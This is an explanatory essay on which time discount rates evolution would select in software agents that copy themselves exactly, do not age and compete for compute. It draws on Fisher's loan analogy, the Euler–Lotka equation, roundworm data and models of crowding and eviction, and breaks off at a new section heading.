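# What time preference would evolution select in AI agents that copy themselves and do not age?

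## What does it mean for evolution to select a discount rate?

Time discounting means valuing a later benefit less than an equal benefit now. Economists measure it with a discount rate, the rate at which an agent's choices mark down later benefits, whatever the reason. Someone who is indifferent between 100 dollars today and 110 dollars in a year discounts at 10 per cent a year. More patient agents have lower discount rates.

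Since 1990, a few researchers in economics and biology have tried to derive discount rates from natural selection. Creatures that traded off present and future in ways that produced more descendants passed those tendencies on to more of the next generation. If so, how patient creatures are today should be related to their ancestors' birth and death rates. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson began applying this argument to minds that run as software. Such minds could copy themselves quickly and need never grow old, so their "birth" and "death" rates would differ from those of any animal, and selection might well give them a different attitude to the future. Theorists have given two answers about what that attitude would be, and they seem incompatible.

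Discounting can have very different motives. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) uses "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later consequence, and "time preference" only for a preference for having utility (the economists' measure of how good an outcome is for someone) sooner rather than later. A lender may value next year's repayment less because the borrower could go bankrupt, because the lender expects to be richer by then and to need the money less, or because money in hand could earn interest. None of these reasons is a time preference in the narrow sense. Pure time preference is the discounting that remains after removing the effects of risk, growth and changing wealth, and it may be zero in an agent whose overall discount rate is high.

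### Selection without calculation

A variant here is a heritable type of agent that differs from other types in how it trades present against future. Evolution "selects" a discount rate when the variants whose choices fit that rate come to outnumber all the others. In *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference*, Robson, Szentes and Iantchev (2012) treat each pattern of choice as a genetic type with its own long-run growth rate, and only the types with the highest rate survive. In *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, Robson and Robalino (2025) point out that the fastest-growing type eventually dominates any mixture, whatever the starting proportions.

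Evolution can select a discount rate without any organism calculating one. Predators kill a smaller share of birds than of ground-dwelling mammals of similar size, and Robson and colleagues suggest that this is why birds put more into maintaining their bodies and rearing their young, as a patient investor would. For humans, Robson and Samuelson (2008), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, suppose that selection gave people tastes for food, shelter and status, and shaped those tastes through their effect on ancestral births. When a correspondent doubted that children think far ahead, Hanson (1997), in *Re: Evolved Preferences*, replied that they don't need to, because their choices are what matter, and they spend nearly all their time learning things that will be useful years later.

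*On Evolved Values*, on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, claims that evolved values should produce roughly the behaviour of someone who wants many descendants, but limits this claim to the environments in which selection took place. A discount rate that served a fast-growing population may serve its descendants badly after growth stops.

### A birth as a loan

The link between population growth and interest goes back to *Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, a chapter of the geneticist Ronald Fisher's *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930). Fisher compared the birth of a child to the loan of a life, which the child repays later in offspring. He then asked what interest rate would make the expected repayments worth exactly the one life lent.

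The calculation needs two facts about each age x: the chance l(x) that a newborn lives to that age, and the rate b(x) at which those who reach it reproduce. Multiplied together they give the offspring that a newborn can expect to have at age x. Each of these future births then shrinks by the factor e^(−mx), just as a banker shrinks a payment due in x years, and the interest rate m is the number that makes the total come to one:

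∫ e^(−mx) l(x) b(x) dx = 1

Exactly one value of m solves the equation, and it is the rate at which the population grows once its mix of ages stops changing. It is positive if newborns go on to have more than one offspring each on average (with the usual adjustment for having two parents), and negative if they have fewer than one, in which case the population shrinks.

The calculation is easy for software agents. Suppose each agent makes new copies at a rate of 10 per cent a year and faces a 4 per cent chance of deletion each year, whatever its age. A new agent can expect to make 2.5 copies before it is deleted. Those copies are spread over time, and together they are worth one copy today if discounted at 6 per cent a year. This is also the population's growth rate, which is the copying rate minus the deletion rate.

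Population growth acts like interest because offspring have offspring of their own. If a population doubles every period, a child born now will have become two by the time a child postponed by one period arrives, so the postponed child is worth half as much to the family line. Fisher used the birth and death rates of Australian women around 1911 to calculate a growth rate, m, of 0.01231 a year, or about 1.25% compound interest. He also worked out how much women of each age would contribute on average to future generations. Newborn girls would contribute less than young women because some would die before they could have children, and because the others' children would be born further in the future and so count for less in a growing population.

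Fisher was valuing people's future offspring and did not claim that people's own preferences follow the same rate, but later economists did. Fisher also noticed that even in thinly settled countries, populations grew more slowly than money earned interest. This gap has remained a problem for later economists, including Robson and Samuelson. Human populations barely grew over most of prehistory, yet discount rates estimated from people's choices today are as high as 12 to 20 per cent a year. The growth rate can therefore explain at most part of human impatience.

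### Two variants over a year

A made-up example shows how evolution could select a discount rate. Suppose there are two variants, Early and Late, that start with one agent each, have unlimited hardware, and never have copies deleted. Each Early agent makes one copy of itself every month. Each Late agent makes five copies of itself at the end of every quarter.

Each Late agent makes five copies a quarter and each Early agent makes only three, but Early's copies also make copies during the quarter. One Early agent becomes two, then four, then eight by the end of the quarter, while one Late agent becomes six. After a year there are 4,096 Early agents and 1,296 Late ones. After three years the Late variant has grown to more than two billion agents but makes up only about 3 per cent of the total. Selection is measured by each variant's share of the population, so it favours Early even though both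 variants grow.

Late would have had to make seven copies a quarter to keep up, and a discount rate gives the same number. In a population that doubles every month, a copy loses half its value with each month of delay. Early's three copies are worth 1 + ½ + ¼, or 1¾. Seven copies at the end of the quarter, at ¼ each, are also worth 1¾. Robson and Robalino describe the same kind of trade-off for animals that live up to three periods, where two offspring at age one, four at age two or eight at age three all lead to the same growth.

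An agent that did not discount at all would wait for five copies rather than take three sooner, and its variant would fall behind. A variant can also lose by being too impatient. Suppose waiting brought nine copies instead of five. Late would then multiply tenfold every quarter and reach 10,000 by the end of the year, against Early's 4,096. A variant that valued next month's copy at only a tenth of this month's would turn down the nine copies and fall behind.

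The relevant growth rate is that of the fastest-growing variant available, so it changes with the options. With nine copies available, the fastest population grows by a factor of about 2.15 each month instead of doubling. Robson and Robalino admit that this makes their rule hard to use as a procedure, since one must know the highest growth rate before finding the choices that produce it.

Selection acts on choices, and a single choice is consistent with many discount rates. Any variant that values next month's copy at less than about 64 per cent of this month's will refuse the five copies, so all such variants do equally well on that offer. The range narrows only if agents face many different offers. Robson and Samuelson therefore assume that each newborn draws its own set of opportunities, some richer than others, so that the variety of choices reveals one underlying rate.

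### Agents that copy, do not age and compete for compute

The agents in question have three features that set them apart from animals. All three are assumptions, and the predictions hang on them.

Software can be copied quickly and exactly, which *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) lists among its most basic properties. Given the hardware, a finished mind can be copied at once, while humans need nine months to produce a baby and many years to raise it. In Fisher's terms, the copy starts repaying its loan almost immediately. Exact copying also replaces sex. A gene in a human parent has only an even chance of being passed to a given child, and some evolutionary models treat that as a reason to discount what the child will receive. A copy inherits everything from its original, including how it trades off the present against the future.

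The agents do not age, meaning that an agent's chance of deletion is the same however long it has been running. An animal's chance of dying, by contrast, changes over its life. In the hunter-gatherer figures that Robson and Samuelson cite, it rises from about 1 per cent a year for ten-year-olds to 4 per cent for sixty-year-olds.

An agent that does not age can still be deleted. With a deletion rate of 5 per cent a month, a new copy can expect to run for 20 months, and a copy that has already run for ten years can also expect another 20 months. Shulman and Bostrom think that minds with long potential lifespans could in practice have very short lives, because owners would have good reason to replace them whenever a newer model earned more on the same hardware. In Hanson's scenario of human minds run as software, copies that run out of money face eviction from their hardware. Backups reduce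 the loss, since a restored agent loses only what happened after its last save, and Hanson expects selection to favour minds that regard this as little worse than forgetting a party after drinking too much. But a backup makes no copies unless someone pays to run it. Ageless agents may face more risk in a year than a human does, and that risk is a good reason to discount the future.

Finally, the agents compete for compute, the hardware and energy they run on, whereas animals compete for food, territory and mates. Shulman and Bostrom expect people to build hardware for as long as the agents' output pays for it, so the number of agents could rise exponentially until something else runs short. The compute limit is the largest number of agents that the available hardware and energy can run. A new copy can start without displacing another agent until the population reaches this limit, after which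 it can start only when another agent stops.

### Copies, resources and impatience

An agent's discount rate depends on what it is discounting. Suppose an agent cares only about its lineage's share of the population in the distant future, where the lineage is all the copies descended from it and the resources they hold. If the population grows by 10 per cent a year, the agent will accept 110 copies next year in place of 100 now, but will refuse 105. It therefore discounts future copies at 10 per cent a year.

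Suppose the agent is offered a choice between 100 hours of computer time now and 110 hours next year. If it can invest what it holds at a safe return of 15 per cent a year, it will take the 100 hours, because it could turn them into 115 by next year. Its discount rate on resources is therefore 15 per cent. Its pure time preference is still zero, since it gives the present no extra weight and does everything for the sake of the far future. An observer who saw only its choices about copies or computer time might nevertheless call it impatient.

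Published work does not always distinguish these. Robson and colleagues separate discounting of resources from discounting of utility, but they measure utility in offspring, so their "pure rate of time preference" is the sum of the growth rate and the death rate. Under the narrower definition from Frederick and colleagues, that sum consists entirely of growth and risk and includes no pure time preference.

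### Growth rate or extreme patience

One prediction is that discount rates converge to the population's growth rate. The idea is based on Fisher's loan. Its best-known modern version comes from the economists Ingemar Hansson and Charles Stuart, who asked in 1990 how selection would shape saving between generations. Later models add the death rate to the growth rate. If agents multiply as fast as factories can build hardware, both the growth rate and the discount rate could be very high.

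The other prediction is extreme patience. Hanson (1997) made it in *Evolved Preferences*, a short message to a mailing list, based on Lawrence Blume and David Easley's analysis of selection among investors. By Hanson's account, selection favours the investors who discount the future least, take risks cautiously and hold the most accurate beliefs. Hanson contrasted this with sexual reproduction, which in a stable population should favour discounting by half with every generation, and foresaw a future of "very patient risk-averse asexual Bayesians" (Bayesians revise their beliefs by the rules of probability). Hanson added in the follow-up that the same analysis should apply whether the asexual creatures are immortal or clone themselves.

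It was a conjecture of a few paragraphs, and Hanson has since argued for a version in which selection takes longer. In *Long Views Are Coming*, on Overcoming Bias, he grants that nearly all behaviour so far has served the short term, because planning over long periods is hard, and he expects competition to reward longer views only if it continues long enough. He also concedes that immortals can put the short run first, so a long life does not by itself make an agent patient.

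The two predictions partly answer different questions. The growth-rate prediction concerns how an agent weighs a copy now against a copy later. The patience prediction concerns whether investors who compete to hold wealth have any bias towards the present beyond what returns and risks justify. The agent that refused 105 copies supports both predictions, and so does Hansson and Stuart's own model. As Collins describes that model in *Natural selection and saving*, the discount rate equals the growth rate of the population, but no generation counts for less than any other.

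When copies fill the available compute, the population stops growing and Fisher's interest rate falls to zero, but copies still disappear and others replace them. Definitions alone therefore don't settle whether an agent that delays copying itself loses nothing or finds that a rival has taken the vacant place.

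## What discount rate do the standard models give for agents that copy and do not age?

As long as there is spare hardware, a new copy doesn't displace an existing one, and a variant succeeds by multiplying faster than the others. Most of the theory covers this case. Robson and Samuelson developed the standard version with hunter-gatherers in mind, so adapting it to software means changing the terms that depend on sexual reproduction and death.

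### From births and deaths to a discount rate

In each period of the model, an agent of age τ has x_τ offspring on average. Every agent, newborns included, then survives to the next period with probability S. Variants differ in their values of x_τ, since some reproduce early and others late. Robson and Samuelson assume a very large population in which each agent's luck is independent of the others', so the totals follow the averages. Disasters that strike many copies at once break this assumption and change the result. Independent gambles with the same average number of offspring do not affect growth. By Robson and Robalino's reasoning, a variant that always takes one sure copy grows as fast as a variant that always takes an even chance of two copies or none.

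Two ages are enough to show how the model works. Suppose nobody reproduces after age two, and write N₁ and N₂ for the numbers of agents aged one and two. The agents aged one next period are the newborns who survive this one, and the agents aged two next period are the survivors among those aged one now:

N₁(t+1) = S [x₁N₁(t) + x₂N₂(t)]

N₂(t+1) = S N₁(t)

Whatever mix of ages it starts with, the population eventually settles into steady growth, in which both age groups multiply by the same factor φ each period. (This needs only a mild condition, such as some births at two adjacent ages.) The second line then gives N₂ = (S/φ)N₁. Putting this into the first line and dividing by SN₁ leaves

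φ/S = x₁ + x₂(S/φ)

or, with Φ standing for φ/S,

Φ = x₁ + x₂/Φ

Each additional age adds a term, x₃/Φ² and so on. This is Fisher's loan calculation in discrete steps, and demographers call it the Euler–Lotka equation.

All variants have the same S, so the variant with the highest Φ grows fastest. Suppose an agent has one offspring at age one and two at age two. Its Φ is 2, because 1 + 2/2 = 2. If it gives up the offspring at age one, it needs two more at age two, for a total of four, to keep Φ at 2. A variant with none at age one and three at age two has a Φ of only 1.73, so its share of the population shrinks toward zero.

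Each period of delay therefore has to multiply the number of births by Φ. Expressed as a rate, this is

ln Φ = ln φ − ln S

where ln φ is the population's growth rate and −ln S is the death rate. The headline result of Robson and Samuelson is that selection favours discounting at the sum of the two. An agent that puts off a birth falls behind in two ways: the rest of the population grows in the meantime, and the agent may not live to have the offspring at all.

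The same rule applies to how agents spend resources. In an example from Robson and colleagues, an agent divides a fixed stock between two ages, with diminishing returns at each. At the best division, the last unit spent at the later age yields Φ times as many offspring as the last unit spent at the earlier age. Suppose Φ is 2, the stock is 100 hours of computer time, and the number of copies an agent makes in each period is proportional to the square root of the hours it spends in that period. The agent should then spend 80 hours in the first period and 20 in the second.

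Agents that do not age have no last period in which they can reproduce. If such an agent makes x copies every period, the equation becomes an infinite sum, Φ = x + x/Φ + x/Φ² + …, which simplifies to Φ = 1 + x and does not depend on the survival rate. In continuous time, the population grows at the copying rate minus the deletion rate. The standard model predicts a discount rate equal to this growth rate plus the deletion rate, which is the copying rate.

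### Exact copies and the missing half

Rogers (1994), in *Evolution of time preference by natural selection*, derived a human discount rate from the fact that a child inherits only half of each parent's genes. A mother might give something up now so that her daughter can have it on reaching the mother's present age. The daughter will then have the same prospects of further children as her mother has now, so the benefit would do as much for her as it would have done for her mother. But the daughter has only an even chance of inheriting a rare gene that makes the mother save, so the gene spreads only if the daughter receives more than twice what the mother gives up. Doubling over 28.9 years, the length of a generation in Taiwan in 1906, gives a discount rate of about 2.4 per cent a year. Rogers thought this agreed reasonably well with long-term real interest rates.

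In general, Rogers has the discount rate as

−ln(r)/τ + population growth rate

where τ is the delay and r is the relatedness between the one who pays and the one who benefits. For a mother and daughter r is one half. For an exact copy it is one, and since the logarithm of one is zero, the kinship term vanishes whatever the delay.

This matters much more for software than for people, because the term adds a fixed amount per generation and software generations can be short. If digital minds mixed the traits of two parents and produced a new generation every day, their kinship term would be 69 per cent a day. A smaller term could return if copying were unreliable, because Rogers reads r as the chance that the recipient carries the gene, given that the donor does. If owners retrained their new copies and one in ten lost the original's attitude to the future, r would be 0.9, which adds about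 10 per cent per generation.

Ageing affects the discount rate in Rogers's calculations because older people have fewer children ahead of them, so keeping them alive does less for their genes. Using birth records from nineteenth-century Utah, Rogers calculated that a woman of 20 should discount a benefit to survival over the next five years at 5.9 per cent a year. Over 20 years the average rate falls to 3.2 per cent, so she should value a benefit at age 40 about half as much as the same benefit now. The prospects of an agent that does not age never change, so its discount rate stays the same throughout its life, though that rate could be high or low.

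Robson and Szentes (2008) accept Rogers's approach but reject his figure of 2 per cent for humans. Their comment, *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, has the same title as the paper it criticises. Their simplest objection is that mothers have children at different ages. A mother of 20 who saves for her newborn daughter in this way must wait 20 years and needs about 3.5 per cent a year to double her money. A mother of 30 must wait 30 years and needs only 2.3 per cent. At a market rate of 3 per cent, the younger mother should save nothing for this purpose while the older one would gain by saving more, so the factor of one half does not determine a single interest rate. Robson and Szentes also object that Rogers values all children alike, although those who inherit more have better prospects, and that he ignores the chance that the recipient dies first.

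Sexual reproduction may even make creatures more patient. In the later model by Robson and colleagues, parents who give their offspring only half weight put more resources into their own survival, and a creature that is likely to survive has more reason to wait.

Most of this dispute doesn't apply to exact copies, because both sides trace the half to sexual reproduction. The objection about unequal children still applies, since copies can start with different amounts of hardware. Robson and colleagues find that when asexual parents pass resources to their young, the discount rate on resources depends on the parents' incomes as well as on the rates of growth and death. Parents whose incomes are rising should discount resources at more than the sum of those two rates, because they will be able to give more later, when each extra unit will do less good. By the same logic, a software agent that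 earned more as it gained experience would discount computer time more steeply than it discounts copies.

### Why deletion cancels out

In the standard model, an agent in no danger of deletion is no more patient than one in constant danger, although economists have long treated the risk of death as a reason to discount the future. Robson and Samuelson note that a change in the death rate does not affect the discount rate, because the growth rate changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

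Suppose each agent copies itself at a rate of 0.10 a day. One agent can make an extra copy today, or wait and make several extra copies in ten days, while its ordinary copying continues. The table shows the minimum number of later copies that would make waiting worthwhile at different deletion rates.

| Deletion rate per day | Growth rate per day | Chance that the agent is still running after ten days | What a copy made today becomes in ten days, on average | Copies needed to justify the wait |
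|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 100% | 2.72 | 2.72 |
| 0.04 | 0.06 | 67% | 1.82 | 2.72 |
| 0.08 | 0.02 | 45% | 1.22 | 2.72 |

Without deletion, a copy made today will have grown into 2.7 copies by the time the alternative arrives, so the agent should wait only for more than 2.7 copies. With a deletion rate of 0.04, today's copy will have grown into only 1.82 copies on average, because it and its descendants may be deleted. But the agent also has only a 67 per cent chance of surviving to make the later copies, so it should still wait only for more than 1.82 divided by 0.67, or 2.7 copies. Deletion reduces the expected number of copies from both options by the same proportion, so it does not affect the choice between them.

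Robson and Robalino also express the discount rate as the rate at which the population would grow if nobody died. An ageless agent that copies itself at 10 per cent a day should therefore value a copy a week from now at about half a copy today, even if nothing could ever delete it. While the population can grow freely, not ageing isn't enough to make an agent patient. An ageless agent would be patient if it copied itself slowly. At one copy a century, its discount rate would be 1 per cent a year.

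In the table, the later copies are lost if the agent is no longer running. The discount rate is lower if any surviving copy in the lineage can take up the opportunity. An exact copy is as good a beneficiary as the original, so the risk that one particular agent disappears no longer matters, provided the lineage is large enough to have survivors. With a deletion rate of 0.04, waiting ten days then has to yield only 1.82 copies for each copy given up today, and the discount rate is 6 per cent a day, which is the growth rate alone. With a deletion rate of 0.08, it is 2 per cent. More deletion lowers the discount rate on shared opportunities because copies made today leave fewer descendants.

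Some papers set the discount rate equal to the population growth rate, and others add the death rate. Both can be right about the same population, because the death rate is added only for opportunities that end with the agent that has them, not for those that pass to other copies.

Robson and colleagues suggest that birds invest more in the future than ground-dwelling mammals because predators kill fewer of them. This is consistent with deaths cancelling out of the discount rate, because no wild population grows for long. If numbers stay roughly constant, a species with fewer deaths must also have fewer births, and it is the lower birth rate that goes with a lower discount rate. Robson and Robalino apply the same reasoning to nations. They ask whether Sweden, where people today are unusually patient, had fewer births and deaths in the distant past than Egypt, where people are less patient,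 but they do not have the data to answer.

### When to stop waiting

Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, express these results as a rule that also covers saving, retirement and mining. An agent should wait while the reward grows faster than its discount rate, and act when the two rates are equal. For example, an agent that discounts at 10 per cent a day should wait if the reward is growing by 12 per cent a day, and take it at once if it is growing by 8 per cent.

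The percentage growth rate of most rewards falls over time. If an opportunity starts from nothing and gains one copy's worth of value every day, it grows by 20 per cent a day after five days, 10 per cent after ten and 5 per cent after twenty. An agent with a discount rate of 10 per cent a day should therefore take it on the tenth day. If the rate were 5 per cent, the agent should wait until the twentieth day and would receive twice as much.

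Tannira and Bettencourt trace discount rates to three sources: plain impatience, the risk of not being there to collect the reward, and a standard of comparison that changes during the wait. Their account of evolution uses only the last two. The risk is the agent's death rate, and the changing standard is the growing population, since a given number of offspring is a smaller share of a larger population.

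The rule is most useful for deciding how long to prepare before starting to reproduce. Tannira and Bettencourt find that organisms should delay maturity as long as the delay raises their later fertility by a greater percentage than the discount rate. For a software agent, preparation might mean learning a trade that will pay for its copies. If an agent that prepares for τ days can then make 0.02τ copies a day for as long as it runs, solving their equations gives a best preparation time of 11.7 days and a discount rate of 8.6 per cent a day.

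If every agent faces a deletion rate of 4 per cent a day, the population's growth rate falls from 8.6 to 4.6 per cent a day, but the best preparation time is still 11.7 days. Tannira and Bettencourt write that higher mortality favours earlier reproduction. That is true if the growth rate stays the same, but not if the added mortality is equal for all agents and lowers the growth rate by as much as it raises the death rate.

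The best preparation time depends on when agents are deleted, because in their model only the death rate of the young discounts the wait for maturity. It would fall to 9.3 days if the 4 per cent deletion rate applied only to agents still preparing, and rise to 14.7 days if the rate applied only to agents that had finished. In the second case, agents would be safe from deletion while preparing, so an owner who never deleted an agent in training would favour variants that trained for longer. Such agents would not be strictly ageless, since their risk of deletion would depend on how long they had been running.

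### A worm that starts laying too late

The roundworm *C. elegans* is useful for checking these ideas because most of the worms are hermaphrodites that fertilise their own eggs, so the kinship term hardly matters, and because a colony with plenty of food grows very fast. *A Model of the Effect of Uncertainty on the C elegans L2/L2d Decision* (Avery, 2014) estimates the discount rate in several ways and uses it to study how young worms choose between two paths of development.

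The first estimate applies the Euler–Lotka equation to laboratory worms. An egg takes 64.4 hours to grow into an adult and produce its own first egg. The adult then produces 5.3 eggs an hour until its sperm run out, after about 327 offspring. The equation gives a rate of 0.068 an hour, so the population doubles about every 10 hours. A separate estimate, based on larval growth, assumes that a larva's value is proportional to its size and gives 0.064 an hour.

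Avery looked at sperm production to see whether the worms' own development reflects the rate of multiplication these figures describe. A hermaphrodite must make sperm before it makes eggs, so making more sperm allows more offspring but delays the start of laying. One mutant makes enough sperm for 499 offspring, 172 more than a normal worm, and starts laying 2.6 hours later. Given these numbers, the delay should outweigh the extra offspring, and the mutant should multiply 3.0 per cent more slowly than normal worms. When the two types raced to eat through a supply of food, the measured difference was 2.8 per cent, give or take 0.6.

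Normal worms also delay too long at a discount rate of 0.068 an hour, since they make 327 sperm when the best number would be 204. If 327 is the best number under the conditions in which the species evolved, the discount rate there must have been lower. Avery prefers an estimate of 0.042 an hour, calculated from the timing of the mutant's eggs, but also gets 0.027 from another researcher's measurement of how fast worms make sperm. Avery takes the gap as a sign of how uncertain the method is.

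Avery's explanation is that food is scarce in the wild, so worms there grow more slowly and have fewer offspring than in a laboratory dish. This fits the standard model, in which scarce food lowers the discount rate by slowing reproduction, whereas extra deaths would not lower it if they struck worms of all ages equally.

This is a fairly weak test, though. Avery inferred the discount rate by assuming that the worm's number of sperm is optimal, and nobody measured the rate at which wild worms reproduce to see whether it matches. The worm does show that the model gets about right how much fitness is lost by delaying reproduction in a growing population, and that a creature can have a discount rate built into its anatomy. It also suggests that a software variant that evolved when hardware was scarce could, for a while, wait too long before copying itself once hardware became plentiful.

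### The gap in the human figures

The model does worse with people. Because prehistoric population growth was close to zero, it predicts a discount rate little above the hunter-gatherer death rate of at most about 4 per cent a year, but Robson and Samuelson cite rates of 12 to 20 per cent from people's choices. Even if one accepted Rogers's kinship term and added it in full, the prediction would rise to only about 6 per cent. Tannira and Bettencourt describe a wider gap across experiments on humans and animals, with mortality alone predicting discount rates between a tenth and a hundredth of those observed.

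Robson and Robalino try to narrow the gap from both sides. They start from births instead of deaths, using figures from the Ache, a people of Paraguay who lived by hunting and gathering. An Ache woman in her prime has a probability of about 0.15 of having a daughter in a given year. If women reproduced at this rate from 15 to 45 and none died before 45, the population would grow by 5.5 per cent a year, and by the cancellation result this should also be the discount rate. But the population could then have stayed level only if far more people died than the usual estimates allow, so Robson and Robalino have to suppose that rare disasters caused the extra deaths. They think a rate of about 5 per cent covers most estimates made outside the laboratory. They doubt that the higher rates found in experiments are a good guide to behaviour elsewhere, and suggest that some of the apparent impatience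 comes from people's difficulty in working out what the choices are worth.

Tannira and Bettencourt put more weight on the rewards. If people expect a reward to grow more slowly than the experimenter assumes, or are unsure that it will grow at all, they will take less now, just as someone who discounts heavily would. People who barely have enough to live on may have to take the smaller reward now, however much they care about the future. A high measured rate may therefore reflect people's expectations and circumstances as well as an evolved discount rate.

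The standard model therefore leaves much of human impatience unexplained, perhaps 10 or 15 per cent a year, but the human figures are a poor test of its predictions for fast-copying software. Because the growth term is close to zero for humans, the figures mainly show that death rates are too low to account for people's choices. For an agent that copied itself at 10 per cent a day, the model predicts a discount rate of 3,650 per cent a year, so an error of 10 or 15 percentage points would barely matter. The worm is the more relevant case because its population can grow by several per cent an hour when it finds food.

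## What happens when the compute runs out?

Agents that copy themselves at 10 per cent a day double in number every week, so they soon use up any spare hardware. Once every machine is busy, the population stops growing.

If deletions stayed as rare as before, the agents would become very patient once the compute ran out. In the standard model, an agent discounts at the growth rate plus the deletion rate. The growth rate is now zero, and exact copying has already removed Rogers's kinship term, so agents that do not age discount only at a constant deletion rate. Suppose each agent tries to copy itself 0.10 times a day, while crashes and accidents delete running copies at a background rate of 0.001 a day. With spare hardware, these agents discount at 0.10 a day, so a copy made a week from now is worth about half as much as one made today. At 0.001 a day, it would take a delay of almost two years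 to halve a copy's value.

*Extrinsic mortality and senescence* (de Vries, Galipaud and Kokko, 2023) applies this line of thought to ageing, using imaginary bats that can breed once or twice. Once the colony stops growing, late pups count for as much as early ones. Whether this favours bats that live long and breed late depends on how crowding stops the growth, since it must kill some bats or prevent some births. If it kills older bats, few mothers live to have a late pup, even though that pup would be worth as much as an early one.

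### Who gives way

Suppose all the machines are full, and whenever an agent asks for a new copy, the operator (whoever controls the machines) starts it and deletes a running copy at random to make room. Agents still copy themselves at a rate of 0.10 a day. Since the population stays the same size, deletions must also total 0.10 a day, with 0.001 from accidents and 0.099 from making room for new copies. The discount rate is the growth rate plus the deletion rate, so it is 0 + 0.10 = 0.10 a day, the same as in the boom.

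If the operator never evicts an agent and starts a new copy only when an accident frees a machine, the deletion rate and the discount rate both stay at 0.001 a day. Agents try to copy themselves as often as before, but 99% of attempts fail.

| | Copying attempts that succeed | Deletion rate per day | Average run of a copy | Discount rate per day | Later attempts needed to justify a ten-day wait |
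|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare hardware | all | 0.001 | 1,000 days | 0.10 | 2.72 |
| Full, random eviction | all | 0.10 | 10 days | 0.10 | 2.72 |
| Full, newcomers refused | 1 in 100 | 0.001 | 1,000 days | 0.001 | 1.01 |

The difference grows quickly with the delay. For a 100-day wait to be worthwhile, an agent that faces random eviction needs about 22,000 later copies for each one it gives up today, while an agent with a secure place needs about 1.1.

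In every row of the table, the discount rate equals the rate at which agents succeed in copying themselves. In a full population, this is the turnover, the rate at which new copies replace deleted ones. If the operator let even one copying attempt in ten evict an existing agent, turnover would be about 0.011 a day, and agents would discount eleven times as steeply as they would with full protection from eviction.

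It may seem a coincidence that random eviction brings the discount rate back to exactly its old value. Baldini (2015), in *The Importance of Population Growth and Regulation in Human Life History Evolution*, gives the mathematical reason. In Fisher's equation, the growth rate m shrinks the value of a birth at age x by the factor e^(−mx). If crowding adds c to the death rate at every age, it shrinks the chance of reaching age x by e^(−cx). With zero growth, the equation becomes

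∫ e^(−cx) l(x) b(x) dx = 1

where l(x) now counts only background deaths. Since c has taken the place of m, it must have the same value, and the variant that grows fastest with unlimited room is also the one that wins in the crowd. Bega and Hadany (2026), in *Evolution of Senescence by Damage Accumulation That Accelerates With Age*, write the crowded death rate as the sum of the background rate and the growth rate the population would have with room to spare. Here that is 0.001 plus 0.099.

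Under random eviction, more reliable hardware therefore does not make the evolved agents more patient. If the operator eliminated accidents, evictions would rise from 0.099 to 0.10 a day, and the average copy would still run for ten days. De Vries and colleagues imagine a similar effect in a laboratory, where a researcher kills extra fruit flies to see how a shorter life affects their evolution. The remaining flies have more room and survive better, so total mortality does not change. If the operator instead refuses new copies, halving the accident rate does halve the discount rate.

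Simulations by de Vries and colleagues support this. In them, a type that did not age competed against one that aged but had more offspring, under ten different forms of crowding. When crowding killed all ages equally, the background death rate did not affect how many offspring the ageless type needed to win. This was true whether the deaths came steadily or in purges that removed 90 per cent of the population at once. When young animals could settle only in territories left vacant by a death, a lower background death rate let the ageless type win with fewer offspring.

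Robson and Samuelson's model has no limit on population size, but they say a limit would not affect the analysis if their survival rate is read as the rate that keeps the population constant. This is right for random eviction, because newborns and older agents have the same chance of survival in their model. If crowding prevents births instead, their formula still holds but gives a much lower number, which falls from 0.10 to 0.001 in the example.

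In the cases so far, an opportunity is lost when the agent that has it is deleted. If any copy in the lineage can take it up instead, only the growth rate matters, and that is zero whichever agents are deleted to make room. A large lineage should then prefer 101 copies next year to 100 now, even if agents are deleted at random. A small lineage may die out before then. If each agent is copied and deleted at a rate of 0.10 a day, a lineage that starts with one agent has a 9 per cent chance of surviving for 100 days, so it needs about 11 copies at the end of that time to make up for each one it gives up now.

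### Growth rate or lifetime offspring

Biologists have long used two measures of a variant's success. One is its growth rate, usually written r. The other is R₀, the number of offspring a newborn can expect to have over its lifetime. R₀ gives early and late offspring equal weight, so selection for R₀ alone would favor reproducing early only because of the risk of dying first.

Baldini gives a small example in which the measures disagree. All animals live for exactly two seasons and have two offspring each. Type A has one in each season, while type B has both in the second. R₀ is two for both types. If each type starts from one newborn and grows without limits, A reaches about 2.2 million after 30 seasons and B about 33,000.

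In a population of constant size, the right measure can be r, R₀ or many others, depending on how crowding limits growth, as Mylius and Diekmann (1995) found in *On Evolutionarily Stable Life Histories, Optimization and the Need to Be Specific*. If crowding raises the death rate equally at all ages, as random eviction would for software, selection maximises r, calculated as if there were no crowding. Selection maximises R₀ if crowding reduces, by the same proportion for every variant, either births or a newborn's chance of reaching reproductive age. Refusing newcomers is the software version of this case. In a population held at a constant size, Baldini's type A would still beat type B if crowding killed animals of all ages equally, but the two would be equally successful if crowding only kept newborns out.

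Baldini thinks anthropologists have often missed this, and reworks a well-known model of why humans mature late and live long. Hillard Kaplan and colleagues had concluded in 2000 that a more dangerous environment favours earlier maturity. Baldini gets the same result if crowding reduces fertility, but finds that more danger favours later maturity if crowding raises mortality at every age.

*When Does Evolution Optimize?* (Metz, Mylius and Diekmann, 1996) describes birds that compete for a fixed number of nest sites, which is close to the situation of agents competing for machines. Every spring the sites are assigned by lot among old and young birds, and birds without a site drop out. If each breeding bird raises one chick, two birds compete for every site, so a bird that puts off breeding has only an even chance of being there next year. It should give up one chick this year only for more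 than two next year. In the territorial species that de Vries and colleagues simulate, birds keep their sites for life and the young compete for vacancies. Even if the numbers of sites and birds are the same, a breeding bird in this species can put off breeding without risking its site.

Metz and colleagues also consider birds that lose the lottery but survive to enter it again. An operator could do the same by pausing copies and storing them. Suppose the operator draws lots for the machines every day, and stored copies, like running ones, face only the background risk of 0.001. Stored copies would accumulate until there were 100 copies for every machine, the point at which losses balance new copies. An agent running today would then have a 1 per cent chance of running tomorrow, so it should wait a day to make a copy only if it could then make about 100. To wait 100 days, it would need to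 be able to make about 110, which is only slightly more because its chance of running is the same on every later day. Such agents would strongly prefer gains today to gains later, but would care little how much later those gains came.

### Training for three hours or three years

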